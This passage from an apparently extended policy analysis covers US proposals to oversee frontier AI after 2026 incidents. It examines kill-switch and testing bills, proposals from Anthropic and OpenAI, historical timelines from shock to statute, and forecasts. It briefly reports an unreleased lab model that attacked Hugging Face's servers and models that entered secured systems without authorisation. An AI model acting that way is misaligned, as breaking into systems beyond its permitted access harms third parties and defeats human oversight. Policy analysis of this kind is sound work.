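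It is less clear whether the bill would cover a model that is still being tested. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the shutdown power as applying to a "deployed model", and the bill leaves CISA to write detailed rules on which incidents count. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies learned of the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not inspire the original draft.

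Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal models. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, also describes licensed outside assessors and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the US attorney general and participating states could enforce.

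Its reporting duty covers more cases than its halt power. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore have to be reported even though it hurt nobody. But if the attack was over when the report arrived, the Secretary would have to show that the model still posed an imminent catastrophic risk before ordering a halt.

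The bill's main political difficulty is its effect on state law. Roll Call (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden for three years state rules "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not rules about its use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had praised the kill switch bill, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July version still displaced state safeguards. It also found that the bill gave employees no channel to report violations. Without one, officials would depend heavily on the company and its assessors to learn of a dangerous internal model.

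Two other bills focus on testing before release. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models and to details of their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

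MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The deadline would protect companies from indefinite delay, but if there are too few expert reviewers, a dangerous model could be released before its review is finished. The review would take place before release or after a substantial modification, so it would not stop an accident during an earlier internal test.

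A September 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day if they released a model without taking part. The department would also have to propose options for overseeing superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. The senators asked for a vote in a September 2026 letter, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill has a sponsor from each party, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so it would probably need wider support from both.

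Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit the most capable AI systems. Their proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. Existing models have already done that, so the bill's scope would depend heavily on how many of the criteria a model had to meet.

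Two House plans that Crowell & Moring described in November show that members of the next majority disagree on whether to ban some AI models or mainly regulate how companies build them. Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, until federal safeguards are in place. He would add criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and was elected to the House in November, favours federal safety and transparency rules, independently verified standards, fines and whistleblower protection.

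Any of these halts could cause another crisis. If Homeland Security shut down the model that hospitals use, patients would lose the service just as they would if the company became insolvent. A power to stop a model therefore increases the need for a continuity plan.

### What the companies proposed on 30 November

In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive outlines five elements for a federal law:

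- Developers would assess a model's risks before releasing it and also before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's.
- A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors.
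- The government could stop training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

The 60-day waiting period would give researchers time to test a model before it influenced the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait longer if safety or security work fell behind, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The shorter period supports Amodei's argument that competition makes a lab reluctant to wait the full time alone.

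The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Before passing the first threshold, labs would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what a model is doing.

OpenAI's main suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 at every step, its perplexity is 10. A probability of 1 in 5 gives a perplexity of 5, so lower perplexity means better prediction. For a text of N words or word fragments with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N].

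Perplexity gives regulators one number, but labs' numbers would be comparable only if they were calculated on the same text, divided into words in the same way, and no lab had trained on that text. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking without a matching change in its perplexity. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, and it concedes, in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, that applying the standards will "require some degree of judgment". Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", and it is much less detailed than Amodei's.

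Neither proposal satisfies those who want a ban. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Casar replied that Congress must outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might keep developing AI.

### Would the rules protect the largest labs?

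David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is partly about the threshold a law sets. In October he criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, which treats a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He estimates that today's leading models used roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). California's threshold is 10²⁶.

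His criticism is strong on this point. As computing becomes cheaper, more small companies will cross any threshold set as a fixed number of operations. The Kill Switch Act largely avoids this problem by covering companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model that cost more than $100 million to train at current cloud prices. Startups fall outside it, and $100 million buys more computing as prices fall. But better methods may let a small company build a dangerous model for less.

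The threshold is a weaker reason to reject audits or waiting periods altogether, since Congress can change the number. Some of Amodei's other requests also don't look like regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and he wants companies that obey the federal law to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. An established company trying to shield itself would normally seek protection from stricter state rules and from liability.

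In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has almost the opposite worry, that large labs would find the rules too easy to satisfy. He doubts a law can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't manipulate, and he says labs have not given their embedded evaluators all the access they promised. Both critics could be right about a law that required expensive paperwork but rarely changed what a large lab did.

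### Who limits the government?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more concerned about officials than about companies. It cites the export controls on Anthropic and a warning from Emil Michael, whom it describes as vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence task force. Michael said the administration would probably use the controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". No published threshold defines failure to cooperate, so a company may accept almost any request. Cato fears that a president could use the same discretion to punish a company whose chatbot expresses opinions he considers biased or "woke".

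Companies have some recourse in the courts, although Cato claims they have none. Anthropic won its lawsuit in California over the Pentagon's designation, and in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But a lab would need evidence of a threat, and the Anthropic ruling took six months.

Supporters of wide discretion can reply that nobody can list every dangerous behaviour of a new model in advance, and that an official who has to wait for a precise rule may act too late. This argument justifies a broad emergency power better than it justifies secrecy, because an official can act first and publish reasons a few days later.

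In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) share Cato's objection to improvised controls but want a new expert agency with its own statute. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary rulemaking. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested an industry body modelled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers. Such a body could recruit specialists more easily than a government agency, but its members would judge their competitors and themselves.

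A new statute would not by itself stop officials from jawboning companies, since the legal power to shut down a model would give them more to threaten with. Much would depend on the procedures the law sets. It could require written reasons within days, set a technical standard for lifting a shutdown order, provide a fast appeal, and make the order expire unless a court or Congress extends it. The American AI Security Act already contains one such safeguard, which lets a developer release its model if the government misses its review deadline.

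## How well can past cases predict the next intervention?

Past cases give some idea of how soon officials would act after another shock at a frontier AI lab and what they would do first. They are much less useful for predicting whether a new law would follow.

### The cases side by side

The table shows the number of days from public disclosure to the first binding act that became public, and to the signing of a national statute. A dash means the step was left out of the comparison.

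| Shock | First binding act | Days | Content | Days to a statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, 16 October 2001 | – | – | – | 287 |
| WorldCom, 25 June 2002 | 28 June 2002 | 3 | Executives must certify company reports | 35 |
| Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | – | – | – | 674 |
| Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010 | 28 May 2010 | 38 | Drilling moratorium | None |
| Cambridge Analytica, 17 March 2018 | 24 July 2019 | 494 | $5 billion penalty for Facebook | None |
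| 737 MAX, 10 March 2019 | 13 March 2019 (US) | 3 | Grounding | 658 |
| Wirecard, 18 June 2020 | – | – | – | 350 |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 8 March 2023 | 10 March 2023 | 2 | State takeover | None |
| ChatGPT data leak, 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 (Italy) | 10 | Ban on processing Italian users' data | – |
| Cruise, 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 22 | Permit suspension | – |
| OpenAI's board, 17 November 2023 | By 20 December 2023 | 33 at most | Information demand | None |
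| 737-9 door plug, 5 January 2024 | 6 January 2024 | 1 | Grounding | – |
| Claude Fable 5, 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 0 | Export licence requirement | None yet |
| Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 | 14 October 2026 (US) | 90 (EU: about 41) | Information demand | None yet (141 days) |
| Nvidia, 29 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 18 | Export rule on rented chips | None yet (36 days) |

The median wait is 14 days for the 12 dated acts, using the US figure for Hugging Face, and 3 days for the seven halts and takeovers alone. All seven affected something already in operation, such as a bank, an aircraft or a public chatbot. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and when the company's unreleased model attacked Hugging Face, there was no faulty product to withdraw, and authorities first demanded information. In these cases, the best predictor of the first binding act is whether the failure involves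 a product in use.

The delay in the Cambridge Analytica case was probably shorter than 494 days, because the FTC may have privately demanded documents long before it announced the penalty.

Nvidia's leadership crisis came after all the others, so it is a small test of the pattern. The Commerce Department used its existing export powers within three weeks, Congress held hearings within six, and lawmakers tried to attach new restrictions to a defence bill already moving through Congress. But the older cases gave forecasters no reason to expect a president to press a company's board to reinstate its chief executive.

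### Counting the shocks that produced no law

Four famous laws followed corporate shocks by a median of 504 days, but that sample leaves out shocks that have not led to a law. The four laws came 287 days after Enron, 350 after Wirecard, 658 after the second 737 MAX crash and 674 after Lehman Brothers. By 4 December 2026, 3,184 days had passed since Cambridge Analytica without a federal privacy law, and 141 days had passed since the Hugging Face attack without a federal AI safety law.

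A Kaplan-Meier estimate includes cases where no law has passed yet for as long as they have been observed. Each time a law passes, it takes the cases that were under observation and had no law just before, finds the fraction that still have none, and multiplies the previous estimated share of cases without a law by that fraction.

| Days since the shock | Cases still waiting | Calculation | Share still without a law |
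|---|---|---|---|
| 287 (Enron) | 5 | 100% × 4/5 | 80% |
| 350 (Wirecard) | 4 | 80% × 3/4 | 60% |
| 658 (737 MAX) | 3 | 60% × 2/3 | 40% |
| 674 (Lehman) | 2 | 40% × 1/2 | 20% |

The estimated median is 658 days, the point where the share first falls to half or below. That is about five months later than the simple median, and the whole increase comes from Cambridge Analytica. Hugging Face has no effect because it drops out at 141 days, before the fastest of the four laws, so the calculation starts with five waiting cases instead of six.

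Six hand-picked cases cannot support a precise figure. The estimate that 40% of cases are still waiting for a law at day 658 has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so a rough 95% range runs from almost none to more than 80%. Counting from WorldCom instead of Enron, and from the Goldman Sachs hearing instead of Lehman's bankruptcy, cuts the median wait to 350 days. Adding Deepwater Horizon and Silicon Valley Bank, neither of which led to a comparable law, raises it to 674 days. With two more such cases, more than half would never get a law, and there would be no median.

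The more useful number is how often a law follows. Seven of the US shocks in the table are more than two years old and have an entry in the last column, counting Enron and WorldCom as one. Three of the seven led to a federal statute within two years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, lists as an open question what makes a "warning shot" (an alarming event that falls short of catastrophe) lead to effective change, and the historical cases narrow the answer only a little.

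### How AI labs differ from banks and aircraft makers

A halt is easier when the product runs on the company's own servers. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving a letter, whereas drilling crews in 2010 needed time to stop safely. Officials can also reverse such a halt quickly, so they risk less by acting on thin evidence. But a company can't switch off copies of a model once the weights are on other people's computers, and officials still need the legal power to order a shutdown.

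Investigators can examine the wreckage of an aircraft, but the fullest record of what an AI agent did is usually in the lab's own logs. For now, the lab also often decides when its failure becomes public. Mackenzie Arnold, a director at the legal research institute LawAI, said voluntary reports had proven insufficient. Arnold wants compulsory reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how labs use models internally.

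Banks need charters, aircraft need certificates and driverless taxis need permits, and the agency that grants these approvals can usually suspend them. No US agency licenses frontier models, so an official who wants to stop one has to find a law that applies, as the Commerce Department tried to do with export controls. This makes it harder to predict which agency will act first, and gives the lab more to argue about in court.

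The government is also a customer, and can stop buying without asking a regulator. But the Pentagon's attempt to cut off Anthropic suggests this threat is weaker than it looks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, followed a contract on what Anthropic would be worth when it went public. The estimate fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, then recovered within a day or two. Traders may have thought government business mattered little to Anthropic, or they may have expected a court to step in. An agency that relies on a model also has a reason to keep it running. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that Congress cannot easily anticipate all the choices involved in how agencies use AI, so more disputes over those choices are likely.

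Rivalry with China makes a halt politically harder, especially a halt to training. President Trump also thinks the industry helps drive the US stock market, according to AP. Yet his administration took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, so these concerns don't rule out a halt.

Finally, some of the leading labs are asking for a law, whereas the accounting profession used its influence to soften new rules before Enron. OpenAI published a plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the plan appeared on 2 June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. On 9 September the company urged congressional offices to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", IAPP reported, citing Punchbowl News.

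The labs have a commercial reason to want a federal law, since it could spare them from following several different state laws. State AI laws generally stand unless Congress overrides them, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares China with the United States. The labs' support probably makes a federal statute more likely, but also more likely to resemble what they already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's study of state bills, found that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

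### Washington in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. These majorities let them choose committee chairs and issue subpoenas. They can also block the president's nominees and bargain over spending, as Franzen (2026) explains in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

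Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Giella (2026) writes in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that AI is one of the few subjects on which he might have to reconsider, because it has support in both parties. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told AP that Democrats could try to match their proposals to the legislative framework the White House published in March. That framework covers children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and AI education. A bill limited to those subjects might win Trump's signature, but it would do little about an AI agent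 that breaks into another company's servers.

Public opinion favours some kind of action. In September, 64% of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing "too fast", AP reports. Related measures can also win broad support in the Senate, which voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. But lower electricity bills are easier to support than model safety, because voters can see the cost and legislators don't need a technical test.

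Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills in January but have not agreed on a strategy, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues say that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. They also report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The change would answer a common objection from safety advocates, but without Obernolte the bill could lack the votes to get past a veto. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) warned in August that the question of overriding state laws could block federal legislation altogether.

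The Super Intelligence Force is due to report in February 2027, according to Stan. Trump could then issue an executive order, without Congress, to try to make incident reports compulsory, but the order could bind private companies only if a statute authorized it.

State governments may move faster. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more states. They also won the attorney general's office in five states, including Iowa and Kansas, which are already suing OpenAI.

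### What forecasters expected

Until recently, forecasters who predicted there would be no federal AI law were usually right. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the crowd's final estimate was a 1% chance that such a law would be in place before January 2026, and no law passed. The law firm Steptoe (2026) tracks a selection of AI bills, and by 3 August 2026 it listed only one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That Act prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and does not regulate how companies build models.

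In early 2025 RAND questioned 24 specialists, who became more sceptical of most legal and policy options over three rounds of questioning. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term.

Later forecasts were higher, but they differ widely. In late July 2026, 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 21% chance of such a statute or order in 2026. In early June, a prediction market on whether an AI safety bill would become law by the end of the year stood at 9%, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. Traders had bet only about $99,000 on it, so a few people could have moved the price.

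The wording of these questions matters as much as the numbers. As copied in *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, the Metaculus question counts a new safety requirement only if it comes from a law or an executive order. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, the strongest federal intervention of the year, was neither, so it probably would not have counted. Another contract has the opposite problem, because the rules in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* could count a new ban on exporting AI software even if it required no safety measures.

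Estimates for the next few years are even further apart. In August 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029 (*Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). By November 2025 the figure was 25% (*If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting*, 2025). Early in 2026 users of a play-money market put the chance of US incident reporting requirements by 2028 at 83%, and of testing requirements at 82% (*Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*). Those questions may be easier to satisfy, and the players had no money at stake. All these estimates predate the November election, and most predate the Hugging Face attack.

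### Forecasts for the next shock

The forecasts below assume that, in the first half of 2027, a US frontier AI lab discloses a failure at least as serious as the Hugging Face attack. The percentages are judgements based on the cases and political conditions above, not the output of a model. One outcome cannot prove a 35% forecast wrong, so the last column lists what would weaken the reasoning behind each forecast.

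| Time after disclosure | Forecast | Probability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | If the failure involves a released model, the lab restricts it after a federal order or request | 40% | Officials confirm a serious flaw and leave the model available |
| One week | If the model is unreleased, a federal order stops its training | 3% | Any such order, even a temporary one |
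| Three months | A US or EU authority is publicly known to have sent the lab a compulsory information demand | 85% | Authorities settle for voluntary answers |
| Two years | A federal statute puts binding safety duties on frontier labs | 35% | A bill passes within months despite Trump's opposition, or none reaches a vote in either chamber |
| Two years | At least one more state passes a law on frontier AI safety | 85% | States wait for Congress, or a federal law overrides theirs |

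The 40% forecast for the first week rests mainly on June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. An informal request is more likely than an order, because a request worked with OpenAI and gives the company less to challenge in court. The forecast is below half because both examples come from the same month and administration, and the July attack led to no known halt. If the model is unreleased, officials have no product to withdraw or licence to suspend. The lab would probably pause some of its own work, as OpenAI did, and officials could welcome the pause without issuing an order.

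A fight over who runs the lab would probably not produce a halt. The first federal steps would be statements and perhaps questions from the SEC. Given the Nvidia case, the president might also intervene, particularly if the lab's shares are falling.

**The first three months.** After both the boardroom crisis and the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI received a demand for information within about six weeks. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to send such demands too. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas, and to ask labs how they test and monitor their models (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). A subpoena is compulsory, so Congress could take the first binding step itself. The main reason to doubt that it will is that labs often cooperate, which makes a subpoena less necessary.

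Three of the seven older US shocks (43%) led to a federal statute within two years. The forecast is lower than that, because those seven include some of the best-known reforms and because almost all of the two years would fall within Trump's term. Existing drafts and support from the labs keep it from being lower still. A second serious shock while a bill was waiting for a vote would justify raising the forecast to about 50%, because the WorldCom scandal did so much to get the Sarbanes-Oxley Act through Congress.

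If a federal law passes, it will probably require the largest labs to report incidents, publish safety plans and undergo some form of outside audit. State laws already impose versions of these duties, and the companies have accepted many of them. There is about a one in three chance that the law would also let an official halt a model. The FRONTIER Act includes that power and has sponsors from both parties, but the strictest state bills failed. A ban on superintelligence is very unlikely while Trump can veto it. If one passed, it would mean these forecasts had badly underestimated how far a shock can move Congress.

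The most likely route is an amendment to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill at the end of 2027 or 2028. The aircraft certification law passed this way in 2020, and vetoing a defence bill would do a president more political damage than vetoing a separate AI bill. Early signs would include Republican senators sponsoring the text, or Trump asking for changes instead of rejecting it outright.

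States don't face the same obstacle. California has already gone beyond its first frontier law with SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, according to IAPP. The states where Democrats have just gained full control could copy an existing law before Congress settles which of its committees should handle the subject.
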